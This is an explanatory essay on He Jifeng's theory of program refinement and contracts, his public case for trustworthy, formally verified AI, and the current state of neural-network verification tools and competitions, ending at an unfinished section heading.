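# He Jifeng's case for formal specification and verification of AI systems

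## He Jifeng's work on proving programs correct

He Jifeng (何积丰, born 1943) is a Chinese computer scientist who has spent most of his career studying how to prove mathematically that a program does what its designers require. Since 2017 he has also worked on the trustworthiness of artificial intelligence. He graduated in mathematics from Fudan University in Shanghai in 1965 and joined East China Normal University, in the same city, that year. In 1983 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare invited him to the Programming Research Group at Oxford, where he stayed until 1998 (some accounts date the start to 1984). He then took a post at the United Nations University's software institute in Macau, and from 2002 to 2019 he headed the Software Engineering Institute at East China Normal University. The Chinese Academy of Sciences elected him in 2005, one of 51 new members from 295 candidates.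 The academy's list, *2005年新当选的中国科学院院士名单* (2006), gives his field as computer software and theory.

### Specification, proof and testing

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do, written so that someone can check a proof against it. He Jifeng's lecture slides *Let's Unify Theories of Programming* treat it as the set of observations that the system may produce. The notation uses x for the value of a variable before the program runs and x' for its value afterwards. A program that swaps x and y has the specification x' = y and y' = x. The specification for sorting an array A has two clauses. A' must contain the same items as A, each the same number of times, and no item in A' may come before a smaller one. The first clause is necessary because without it, a program that overwrites the whole array with zeros would meet the specification.

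Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification for every input covered, whereas testing only samples inputs. Suppose the specification requires y' > x for every whole number x from 0 upwards, where y' is the final value of y, and a programmer writes y := x × x. The program passes any test on a number from 2 upwards, but anyone who tries to prove that x × x > x for all these numbers gets stuck at 0 and 1, where the program is wrong. A good tester would try 0 and 1, but in a large program nobody knows in advance which inputs will fail, and trying them all is rarely possible. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them at a billion a second would take more than 580 years.

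Bowen (2026), in *Tony Hoare*, traces the idea of proving programs correct to a 1949 paper by Alan Turing. Robert Floyd published similar ideas in 1967, apparently without knowing of Turing's, and Hoare turned them into a logic in 1969. A statement in Hoare's logic has the form {p} program {q}, which means that if p holds before the program runs, and the program finishes, then q holds afterwards. Bowen recounts that when Hoare joined Microsoft Research in 1999, he found programmers widely using assertions like p and q for testing and debugging, but hardly at all for proof.

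### Programs as predicates

By the 1990s, computer scientists had several rival ways of giving programming languages a mathematical meaning. Hoare and He set out to bring these together in *Unifying Theories of Programming* (1998). Hoare later wrote, in a passage Bowen quotes, that "all of the new results were due to" He Jifeng. Hoare described his own share as discussing the goals and writing much of the English prose.

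The book's central idea is that programs and specifications are both predicates, statements that are true or false of given initial and final values. If the only variables are x and y, the instruction x := x + 1 is the predicate "x' = x + 1 and y' = y", where x' and y' are the final values. Running one program after another means that the first can reach some intermediate state from which the second can reach the final state. A free choice between two programs is the "or" of their predicates. The specification "x' > x and y' = y" is also a predicate, but a looser one.

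Correctness then reduces to implication. A program P refines a specification S when P implies S for all values of all the variables:

[P ⇒ S]

The square brackets stand for "for all values". In *A Tutorial Introduction to Designs in Unifying Theories of Programming*, Woodcock and Cavalcanti (2004) check the two predicates just given by replacing x' with x + 1 and y' with y, which leaves x + 1 > x and y = y, both true. The specification allows x to grow by any amount, and the program increases it by 1. Refinement always reduces the choices open to a program, as *Automated Verification of Reactive and Concurrent Programs by Calculation* (2020) explains in presenting a later verification method built on the same theory.

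Woodcock and Cavalcanti consider it a significant achievement that this one definition works for every style of programming in the book. The definition also gives a meaning to half-finished designs, since some parts of a formula can be code while others are still specifications.

The predicate "false" implies everything, so by this definition it refines every specification. Computer scientists call it a miracle, and no machine can run it because it has no possible final state. A proof of refinement is useful only if the implementation can run, so Hoare and He also require feasibility, meaning that some final state must be reachable from every initial state.

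### Contracts

The plain version of the theory goes wrong over programs that never finish. Take a loop that runs for ever and put the instruction x := 5 after it. The algebra reduces the pair to x := 5, as though the endless loop were not there. Hoare and He repair this with two extra variables: ok, which is true if the program has started, and ok', which is true if it has finished. They then restrict attention to predicates of a particular shape, which they call designs and which are in effect contracts:

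(P ⊢ Q) means (ok and P) ⇒ (ok' and Q)

A specification consists of an assumption P and a commitment Q. If the program starts in a state where P holds, it will finish, and Q will hold when it does. If P doesn't hold at the start, the program may do anything, including run forever.

A new contract (P₂ ⊢ Q₂) refines an old one (P₁ ⊢ Q₁) exactly when two conditions hold:

[P₁ ⇒ P₂] and [(P₁ and Q₂) ⇒ Q₁]

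The assumption may only become weaker, so that the new version works wherever the old one had to. And under the old assumption, the new result must imply the old result. Take the contract

x ≥ 0 ⊢ y' > x

and the proposed refinement

true ⊢ y' = x + 1

The first condition requires that x ≥ 0 implies true, and anything implies true. The second requires that x ≥ 0 and y' = x + 1 together imply y' > x. Substituting x + 1 for y' gives x + 1 > x, which holds for every number. Both conditions hold, so anyone relying on the old contract can accept the new one without looking at the code.

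A refinement has to keep the old guarantee only under the old assumption. The contract "true ⊢ y' = 2x + 1" is therefore also a valid refinement, although for x = −3 it gives −5, which is smaller than −3. The old contract doesn't allow negative inputs, so its users never encounter this failure. The contract "x ≥ 10 ⊢ y' = x + 1" is not a refinement. Its formula is fine, but its assumption is stronger than the old one, so a user who passes in 3 loses the guarantee.

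### Replacing the data

In these examples the program and the specification share their variables, but in real designs they often don't. A designer thinks of a set of customers, while the machine stores a list, or an index spread over blocks of a disk. In *Data Refinement Refined*, He, Hoare and Sanders (1986) worked out when the machine's version can replace the designer's.

They define a data type as a space of values with an operation that initialises it, named operations that programs may use, and a final operation that turns the stored value into a visible result. A concrete type refines an abstract one if every complete program written with these operations can produce on the abstract type any result it can produce on the concrete type. This definition is right, but nobody can check it directly because there are infinitely many programs.

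So the paper supplies rules that deal with one operation at a time. The designer chooses a relation R that links each abstract value to the concrete values that may represent it. R is a "downwards simulation" if three conditions hold:

- Initialising the concrete type leads only to values that one could also reach by initialising the abstract type and then crossing over by R.
- For each operation, crossing over by R and then running the concrete version leads only to values that one could also reach by running the abstract version and then crossing over.
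- Crossing over by R and then finalising gives only results that the abstract type could give.

Suppose the abstract type is a set of numbers, the concrete type is a list that may contain repeats, and R links each set to every list that has exactly its members. Inserting 3 puts a 3 at the front of the list. The new list always has the old members plus 3, so it represents the enlarged set, and the condition holds. Now suppose that deleting 3 removes only the first 3 in the list. The list [3, 3] represents the set {3}. Concrete deletion leaves [3], but abstract deletion leaves the empty set, which only the empty list represents, so the condition fails. The failure shows that either deletion must remove every copy, or insertion must refuse duplicates and R must exclude lists with repeats. Tests that never inserted the same number twice would have missed this mistake.

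An "upwards simulation" uses a relation from concrete values to abstract ones. It covers cases that the downwards rule cannot, such as a concrete type that postpones a free choice which the abstract type makes at once. He and colleagues prove that either kind of simulation guarantees refinement. They also prove that whenever a concrete type refines an abstract one, an upwards simulation links the abstract type to an equivalent type without free choices, and a downwards simulation links that type to the concrete one.

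The guarantee covers all programs that access the data only through those operations, including programs not yet written, because the proof is by induction on program structure. Earlier methods, including one that Hoare published in 1972, used a function to match each concrete value with the single abstract value it represented. The 1986 rules drop that restriction and allow both the abstract and concrete operations to be nondeterministic. In *Prespecification in data refinement*, Hoare, He and Sanders (1987) showed how to calculate the loosest acceptable specification of each concrete operation from the abstract operation and the simulation, so a programmer can derive what deletion has to do instead of guessing and checking.

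The same mathematics applies to compilers, with the source program as the abstract side and the machine code as the concrete side. He worked on this in ProCoS ("Provably Correct Systems"), a group of European projects that ran from 1989 to 1997. According to Bowen, their scope ranged from requirements through programming and compilation to hardware.

### Building a large system in proved steps

He Jifeng's slides give laws that let a team prove a large program correct in steps rather than all at once. If a design D refines the specification S, and a program P refines D, then P refines S. A team can therefore move from requirements to code through as many intermediate designs as it likes, and prove only that each refines the one before. Under another law, if P refines S, then replacing S with P in a larger system refines that larger system. One group can thus design the whole system around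 a part's contract while another group is still writing the part. Woodcock and Cavalcanti add that a team can prove a list of requirements one at a time, and an if-then-else one branch at a time.

Contracts also let developers check whether two parts of a program fit together. When one part runs after another, the earlier part's commitment must guarantee the later part's assumption. For example, the first part might have the contract "x ≥ 0 ⊢ y' > x", and the second might divide 100 by y, assuming that y ≥ 1. Any whole number greater than x is at least 1 when x ≥ 0, so the second part can safely follow the first. The second team doesn't need to know whether the first team's code computes y as x + 1 or 2x + 1, because both satisfy the contract.

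According to University of Cambridge lecture slides on program verification, this way of working, known as "correct by construction", reveals errors earlier than proving a finished program does, and it keeps a record of the reasons for design decisions. The laws make errors visible earlier because a faulty design step fails its own proof before anyone builds on it. He Jifeng told the Shanghai magazine 新民周刊 (2021) that a project led by his university on trustworthy control software had contributed to China's automatic spacecraft docking and to Shanghai's first driverless metro line.

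### What the method presupposes

This approach depends on someone being able to write the specification. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so if a sorting specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input, a program that fills the array with zeros satisfies it. A complete specification for sorting fits on one line. The specification for a train's control software is long, but engineers can state what the doors and brakes must do.

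The program also needs a semantics, an exact mathematical account of what each instruction does, and that account has to match the machine. The refinement above relied on x + 1 being greater than x, which is true of whole numbers but not always of 64-bit integers, where adding 1 to the largest commonly wraps round to the most negative. The theory can include such facts once someone has noticed them. He Jifeng, for instance, assumes for every assignment that the machine can evaluate its expression, so an instruction containing a division carries the condition that the divisor is not zero.

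Finally, the system must have parts whose proofs can be combined. Each part needs its own contract, short enough to be useful and complete enough that other teams can ignore how the part works internally. Without such contracts, the step-by-step laws can't be applied, and the only option is to prove the whole system correct at once.

A learned system's behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, not from rules written by a programmer. Its arithmetic is as exact as any program's, but people mostly use learning for tasks they cannot specify, such as recognising a pedestrian, so it may not be possible to write the specification. Training also does not divide the system into parts with their own contracts, so proofs about separate parts may not combine into a proof of the whole.

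## What He has said about trustworthy AI

Before he took up AI, He Jifeng led a national research programme on trustworthy software. The book he edited on the subject in 2024 centres on four problems: how to measure the trustworthiness of software, how to construct and verify it, how to control it as it evolves, and how to give it a trusted environment to run in. The refinement proofs from his Oxford years belong to construction and verification. The other problems arise because a proof covers one version of a program, on a machine that behaves as the proof assumes. If a programmer changes a line, someone must redo the part of the proof that depended on it. If the operating system corrupts a stored value, the proof no longer describes what happens.

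These problems look harder for learned systems, although this is an inference from the programme's list, not He's own claim. A programmer who fixes a bug changes a few lines and can usually keep the proofs about everything else. Retraining a neural network may change every parameter, so proofs about the old parameters no longer apply. A learned system's environment is also larger because it includes the training data, and someone who tampers with that data can change the system's behaviour without touching its code.

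### The 2017 proposal

In November 2017 He Jifeng spoke at the Xiangshan Science Conference, a Chinese series of small meetings on new directions in research. According to CAICT's *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he was the first person in China to propose "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能). The term means AI that has qualities such as safety, explainability, fairness and privacy protection. CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a state think tank that wrote the white paper with a research institute of the online retailer JD.com. The white paper credits him only with introducing the concept in China, which he could have done without having any method for proving that a neural network has these qualities.

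The idea soon had official backing. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China must ensure the security, reliability and controllability of AI, and in June 2019 the G20 proposed principles that included trustworthy AI. By 2021 "trustworthy AI" covered much more than proof. For example, CAICT recommended new legislation and commercial insurance for AI, which pays out after the kind of failure a proof is meant to rule out. It also recommended two technical methods: federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place, and differential privacy.

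Differential privacy is a useful case because it has an exact specification. A procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's record, the probability of any outcome from one is at most e^ε times its probability from the other, where ε is a number the designer chooses. Suppose a survey asks a yes-or-no question, and each person answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and lies with probability 1/4. A "yes" then has probability 3/4 if the person's true answer is yes, and 1/4 if it is no. The ratio is 3, and it is also 3 for a "no", so the survey meets the definition with e^ε = 3 for any group of participants.

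That is a proof in He Jifeng's sense, since it covers every possible set of data. It is possible because the claim is about the procedure that handles the data, which a person wrote. No formula for explainability is as widely accepted, so a developer who wanted to prove that a model is explainable would first have to define the term.

His university has moved towards applying formal methods to AI. The summer school he founded in 2004 covered the subject in 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025. These themes are better evidence of what his university considers worth teaching than of his own views.

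### The argument in premises

The main evidence for his own views is two news articles about the 2026 World Laureates Forum (世界顶尖科学家论坛), where he spoke at a session on AI on 30 October. 羊城派's *何积丰院士谈AI时代人才的三种能力* (2026), from the news app of a Guangzhou newspaper group, has several direct quotations but nothing on formal methods. 王's *可信能力将成为AI下一个“决胜点”* (2026), in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports in one sentence of paraphrase that He Jifeng favours formal methods for AI. He may have argued the case more fully elsewhere, particularly between 2017 and 2026.

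Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. As AI becomes more capable, its misuse can do more damage. He Jifeng said this on 30 October 2026, and called for safeguards that identify risks and let people trace who is responsible when something goes wrong.
2. AI output can read fluently and still contain flaws, which will mislead people who lack a solid grounding in the subject. This also comes from the talk of 30 October.
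3. Testing cannot solve this problem, because it only samples inputs. This is an inference from his theory of programs. Neither article has him applying it to AI.
4. AI systems must therefore be explainable, verifiable and traceable. In the same talk he said that AI "should never be a black box".
5. Developers should build trustworthiness into the whole of research and development, and use formal methods and alignment techniques to put safety mechanisms in place early. This is 王's paraphrase, published on 10 November 2026.
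6. Formal methods work on learned systems. This is again an inference. The argument fails without it, and neither article gives his grounds for believing it.
7. People must supply the goals and the standards of judgement. He said so on 30 October about AI in general. That this also limits what a proof can do is an inference.

The opening premise is true but gives little support to formal verification. A translation program that provably meets its specification will translate a fraudster's letters as accurately as anyone else's. Verification helps against malfunction, so the argument would be better if it started with systems where a malfunction kills people. He knows such systems well, including the spacecraft docking and the driverless metro, though his project there concerned control software, not neural networks.

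The strength of the premise about testing depends on how rare failures must be. If a system passes n tests drawn at random from the situations in which it will be used, one can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Passing 3,000 tests without a failure is therefore enough to claim fewer than one failure in a thousand, which may be fine for a film recommender. Claiming fewer than one in a billion requires about 3 billion tests without a failure. A train controller that makes ten decisions a second makes a billion in a little over three years, so even that rate might mean a failure every few years on every train. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for an input that fails.

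The remark about black boxes is harder to reconcile with his earlier work than it seems. Contracts let one team use another team's code without looking inside it. The code is a black box to the team using it, but they can trust it because somebody else could read it and prove the contract. With a large neural network, anyone who has the parameters can read them, but even its makers can't say what most of them are for. If that is his worry, his real demand is that someone be able to do the proof, and explainability matters as a means to it. If he wants every user to understand the system, he is asking for something that his own theory was designed to make unnecessary.

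He Jifeng's case depends on the premise that formal methods work on learned systems at all. Neither article contains a technical account of how to verify a neural network. They don't specify a property to prove, give an algorithm, or indicate how large a network he thinks a proof could cover. Other experts in the field doubt the premise. Wu (2025) reported in *Turing Award Laureate* that one of them, the Turing Award winner Joseph Sifakis, rejects model checking for AI systems. So far, He Jifeng's public case is a recommendation from someone with a long record in the subject, and the technical argument for it has to come from other people's work.

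### Alignment and the limits of proof

In the same sentence that reports He Jifeng's support for formal methods, 王 mentions alignment and describes developers using both to build in safety at the stages of "knowledge understanding" and "risk mitigation". 王 doesn't explain these stages or say which technique belongs to which stage, so any account of how the two techniques fit together is guesswork.

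Value alignment, which means making a model's behaviour agree with human values and intentions, usually by training, is a very different tool from a formal contract. Imagine that a company trains a chatbot to refuse requests for poison recipes until it refuses all 10,000 test requests. The company has good evidence about requests like those in the test, but it has no contract, because it can't state an assumption about the wording of a request under which the model will always refuse. A proof would have to cover every wording that the assumption allows.

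One sensible approach would be to use training for values that nobody can write down exactly, and proof for the ordinary code around the model. Suppose an AI agent can make payments but needs a person's approval for any payment over a fixed limit. A programmer can write that rule as a few lines of code outside the model and prove that no payment over the limit goes through without approval, whatever the model outputs. The agent could still waste money on payments under the limit. This approach is consistent with what 王 reports, but there is no evidence that He Jifeng has it in mind.

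Two claims later in 王's article could describe the limits of proof, but 王 does not attribute either to He Jifeng. The first is that AI systems based on statistical prediction can never be 100 percent accurate, and that agents may always do something unpredictable. The second is that future systems may need physical and logical laws as a new technical foundation. Even if He Jifeng had made these claims, they would not settle where proof ends, because a system can be inaccurate in general and still have some provable property, as the payment rule shows.

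According to 羊城派, He Jifeng thinks AI is good at carrying out tasks and generating results but has difficulty defining real research problems and spotting hidden flaws, so people must establish the body of knowledge, the criteria for judging results and the goals of the task. In the terms of his earlier work, most of this amounts to writing the specification, which a proof takes as given.

### Checking the output

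Most of the October talk was about education. He said that students used to acquire knowledge to produce answers themselves, but that basic knowledge is now an "inner yardstick" for checking AI's answers. He said teachers should develop the ability to define problems, verify AI output and make moral judgements. He also recommended training in debugging and in fault injection, which means deliberately putting an error into a working system to see whether a person or a safeguard catches it.

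A sorting program makes a simple exercise of this kind. A teacher alters the program so that it drops repeated items, then gives it the list 4, 2, 4, 1. It returns 1, 2, 4, which looks right because the numbers are in order. Only a student who remembers that sorting must keep every item will notice that a 4 is missing. That student is checking the result against a remembered specification, which is probably close to what He Jifeng means by a yardstick.

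Verifying an output in this way takes much less work than verifying the system that produced it. If S(x, y) means "y is an acceptable answer to x" and f is the AI system, then verifying the system means proving S(x, f(x)) for every input x, while verifying an output means checking it only for the x at hand. Checking doesn't require knowledge of how the AI works. For a sorted list, it involves comparing neighbours and counting items. The result covers only that list, so the next one needs its own check.

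The talk therefore shifts some of the burden of verification from the model to its output, and from the developer to the user. Some stays with the model and its developer, because he also said that the systems themselves must be verifiable. The Chinese word 验证 covers both formal proof and ordinary checking, and in the passage on education he seems to mean ordinary checking, in which a trained person examines a result closely. Such checks are limited because AI can produce work faster than experts can read it, and a driverless train has to brake before anyone could review the decision. Many answers, such as diagnoses, can also take as much skill to check as to find.

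When an AI system's output is a program, his older methods are exactly what a checker needs. A person can write a specification S and ask for a proof that the program P refines it, [P ⇒ S]. P is ordinary code with an exact meaning, so the proof is the same whether a person or a neural network wrote it. The AI can also write the proof, because a small conventional program can check each step, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. The guarantee then covers every input to P, though the network that produced P remains unverified. He does not make this argument in either article, but it follows directly from the theory that he and Hoare published in 1998, and it needs no assumption about verifying neural networks.

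It also suggests a different reading of his doubts about AI's ability to spot hidden flaws. AI tools already find many software flaws that human reviewers have missed, so people need not do all the checking. But people still have to decide what counts as a flaw. For a program, that means writing S, or at least reading an AI's draft of it closely enough to notice a missing clause.

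## Specifying and verifying a neural network

Once training stops, a neural network's parameters no longer change, so the network is a fixed function. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, combines them using those parameters, and returns another list of numbers. It is therefore a program like any other, and we can use proofs to reason about it.

Most of the steps are multiplication and addition. Each unit of the network then applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, z. This function is very often ReLU, defined as max(0, z). If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z; otherwise it outputs 0.

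### Contracts for networks

Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define a network's specification as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. With X for the permitted inputs and P for the acceptable outputs, this is a contract in Hoare and He's form:

x ∈ X ⊢ y' ∈ P

Their contracts also require the program to finish, which an ordinary feed-forward network always does because it performs a fixed number of operations.

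For image classifiers, the usual contract is about robustness. The network gives each label a score, and the label with the highest score wins. Take an image x₀ whose correct label is c, and a small number ε. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it meets this contract:

every pixel of x is within ε of the same pixel of x₀ ⊢ label c has the highest score

Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light that a network classified as green after a single pixel changed. A proof of local robustness rules out such failures, but only for changes within ε and only around that photograph. Proofs for a thousand photographs don't cover a new one, nor do they amount to a specification of "recognises traffic lights". A person also has to supply the correct label. Some researchers define robustness without it, requiring only that the label stay the same as the one the network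 gives x₀. Under that definition, a network that classifies a red light as green is robust if it keeps doing so when the pixels change slightly.

Contracts are easier to write when the inputs are physical quantities. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, is a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs, which describe the positions and speeds of two aircraft, so engineers can state what the advice must be over ranges of speed and distance, much as they would for hand-written control software.

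### A proof by cases

A network with two inputs and two units is small enough to verify by hand:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the contract requires y ≤ 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation tracks the range of each quantity. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of h₂, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the contract, because the method treats the two units as independent. h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 1, so they can't both be 1 at once.

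A more careful proof considers whether each unit is active:

| h₁ | h₂ | y equals | Largest possible y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| active | inactive | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| inactive | active | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| inactive | inactive | 0 | 0 |

In each case the max disappears and y is a linear formula whose largest value is easy to find. The value of y does not exceed 1 in any of the four cases, and they cover every input, so the network meets its contract.

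### Why the cases multiply

With n units there can be 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Many of them can't occur, but verification includes finding out which ones.

No shortcut is likely to remove this difficulty for all networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of test problems that Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built from logic puzzles. Manino turned each puzzle into a small network that violates its contract exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore provide a fast way to solve every puzzle of this type, and computer scientists know of no such method.

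Practical tools avoid most of the cases by computing better bounds. If the input z of a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then max(0, z) never rises above the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). In the example l is −1 and u is 1 for both units, so

h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2

Adding the two gives y ≤ x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This proves the contract without checking any cases. It works because the bounds are formulas in the inputs, so x₂ cancels when they are added. Bound propagation generalizes this method by carrying such formulas through the network layer by layer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang class it as sound but incomplete, meaning that every contract it proves is true, but it sometimes fails to prove a true contract.

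If the contract had required y ≤ 1.2, a bound of 1.5 would not have been enough. The tool would then use branch and bound, which splits the problem by whether one unit is active, recomputes the bound on each side, and splits again only where the bound is still too high. Suppose the tool splits on h₁ first. When h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most (x₁ + x₂)/2 and therefore at most 1. This settles two of the four cases at once. When h₁ is active, the bound is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which still reaches 1.5 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The tool therefore splits this side on h₂ and gets two exact cases, and y is at most 1 in each.

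The proof needs three cases instead of four, and the reduction grows quickly with the size of the network. In a network of 300 units, a branch that closes after ten splits removes up to 2²⁹⁰ cases. On some networks, few branches close early and the tool runs out of time.

A contract may also be false. If the contract had required y ≤ 0.9, the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 would refute it, since y is then 1. Many tools search for such a counterexample before they attempt a proof, because one is enough to show that the contract is false.

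Researchers at East China Normal University, He Jifeng's university, have worked on this search. In 2021 Xingwu Guo, Min Zhang and four co-authors, not including He Jifeng, published a method called eager falsification. If a classifier has ten labels, proving robustness means showing that none of the nine wrong labels can overtake the right one. The method estimates which wrong label is most likely to do so and checks it first, so the tool finds failures sooner when a network isn't robust. It saves little time on a robust network, because the tool still has to rule out all nine. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, still drew on the method in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues.

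### Retraining

Suppose retraining changes the last line of the example to y = 1.4h₁ + h₂. At x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 the output is now 1.4, which is above the old network's maximum. Checking the four cases again shows that 1.4 is the highest possible output, so the new network still refines the contract y ≤ 1.5. The change would cause problems only for a programmer who had noticed that the old outputs never went above 1 and had relied on that.

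Retraining may invalidate the old proof even when the contract still holds. With the new weight, the straight-line bounds add up to 0.7 + 1.2x₁ − 0.2x₂, which reaches 1.9, so the quick proof no longer works. If retraining had raised the weight to 1.6, the contract itself would have been false. Developers can't use the old proof to tell these situations apart, because every step used the old weights, so they normally have to run the verifier again from the start.

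The list of cases is still useful, though. In the example, the same four cases prove the contract for the new network once the formulas are updated. *Incremental Verification for Neural Network* (神经网络的增量验证), by Liu, Chi and colleagues (2025), presents DeepInc, a tool built on this idea. Most of them work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software, and He Jifeng is not an author.

DeepInc starts from the tree of cases that an existing verifier, Marabou, produced for the old network. For each case that Marabou closed, DeepInc fixes the same units as active or inactive, recomputes the bounds with the new weights, and checks whether they still rule out a violation. If they do, the case stays closed; otherwise, an ordinary search resumes from that case. When the old network had a counterexample, DeepInc first looks for a new one in the same part of the tree. *Incremental Satisfiability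 Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, includes a proof that this procedure proves a contract exactly when the contract holds.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepInc on five ACAS Xu networks and seven properties. In one set of runs they changed every weight at random by up to 0.1, 1, 3 or 5 percent, and in another only some of the weights. DeepInc beat Marabou in 81 percent of cases and took about half the total time. Between 86 and 89 percent of the closed cases stayed closed without a new search, and that share hardly fell as the changes grew.

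DeepInc was about 42 times as fast as Marabou when the contract was false, but only 1.6 times as fast when it was true, which is the result a developer hopes for after retraining. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in their comparison with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, where they report a marked speed-up for networks that violated the contract both before and after the change.

The 2023 experiment also tested only fairly mild changes. It used random noise of a few percent rather than training on new data, and none of the changes altered a verdict. It therefore provides little evidence of how well DeepInc works when retraining breaks a contract that used to hold.

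Work on other networks supports the same conclusion. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested their own incremental tool on 1,445 problems from 15 image classifiers. The tool clearly outperformed earlier ones on problems with counterexamples, but only matched an existing incremental tool where the contract was true.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* comes closer to Hoare and He's theory, because it defines a refinement relation between verification problems. The verifier records combinations of active and inactive units it has found impossible, and they remain impossible in any refined problem. In the two-unit example, h₂ can't be active if both inputs are at most 0.4, so it can't be active if both are at most 0.3 either. Reusing these records saves work on a series of related questions about one network,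 such as how large ε can be before robustness fails. The records can't safely be reused after retraining, since new weights can make an impossible combination possible.

### What the tools can prove

The annual competition VNN-COMP gives the best picture of what verifiers can do. Each problem consists of a network, a contract and a time limit, and the organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost. A correct verdict earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026 there were 13 tools, and the main track had 3,373 problems.

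The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the problems, or 94 percent, including 1,182 where it found a counterexample. Nearly a third of all the problems concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 91 percent of the rest.

| Networks | Parameters | What the contract requires | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
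|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Correct turn advice over ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Robust and monotonic estimates within a set range | 62 of 62 |
| Power-grid control | 4,000 to 680,000 | Predictions that nearly satisfy the grid's physical limits | 68 of 69 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Robustness | 160 of 200 |
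| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Robustness | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness | 18 of 18 |

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every verification problem for it. There were only 18 of these problems, however, and some allowed just one pixel to change. Transformers, which underlie today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The developers of α,β-CROWN also chose the transformer problems and left out those that a simple method could prove or refute. The percentages therefore apply to a hand-picked set of problems and don't measure the chance of verifying a network in general.

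ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, a remarkable result if correct. However, the set contains hardly any false contracts, so a faulty tool that reported a proof for every problem would also get full marks. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other problems, so I would be wary of this result.

In a separate experiment in the 2026 report, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with methods that make robustness easier to prove, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. One classifier labelled 83.5 percent of the images correctly, and the tool could prove 66.0 percent both correct and robust to brightness changes of 2 steps on a 255-step scale. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Even networks trained for verification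 leave a large share of images without a guarantee, and training for more robustness lowers accuracy.

The contracts most like those in He Jifeng's railway and spacecraft work concern controllers. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems in one set about whether a controller keeps a simulated drone stable throughout a region of states. Another small network, trained to approximate the physics, simulates the drone's motion. A proof therefore covers the approximation, and someone still has to show that a real drone behaves closely enough like it.

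Computer arithmetic causes a similar gap. Many verifiers model the network in exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds its results. An output very close to the limit can therefore satisfy the contract in exact arithmetic but violate it after rounding. PyRAT, a French verifier that came third, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

Verifiers are also programs, and they have bugs. The organisers penalised one answer from α,β-CROWN, 94 from fourth-placed NeuralSAT, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 problems. Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Ladner and colleagues would like to eventually require every tool to provide proofs of its verdicts that other software can check.

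## Where proof stops for large models

Joseph Sifakis, a prominent sceptic about verifying AI, comes from the field of formal methods. He shared the 2007 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for developing model checking. Like He Jifeng, Sifakis is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Right Way to AI* (2025). A model checker takes a description of a system as a set of states and the moves between them, then explores every state the system can reach. For example, two traffic lights at a crossing, each red, amber or green, have nine joint states, and the tool can confirm that no sequence of moves turns both green.

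According to Wu, Sifakis said in Shanghai in October 2025 that model checking cannot verify an AI system against rules such as "never harm humans" or "maintain fairness", because the technique needs a mathematical model and "we cannot extract mathematical models" from neural networks. His examples also imply a separate claim, that nobody can write such rules as formulas. A faster verifier might make up for the lack of a convenient model, but it would still need the rule written as a formula.

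### Whether a model exists

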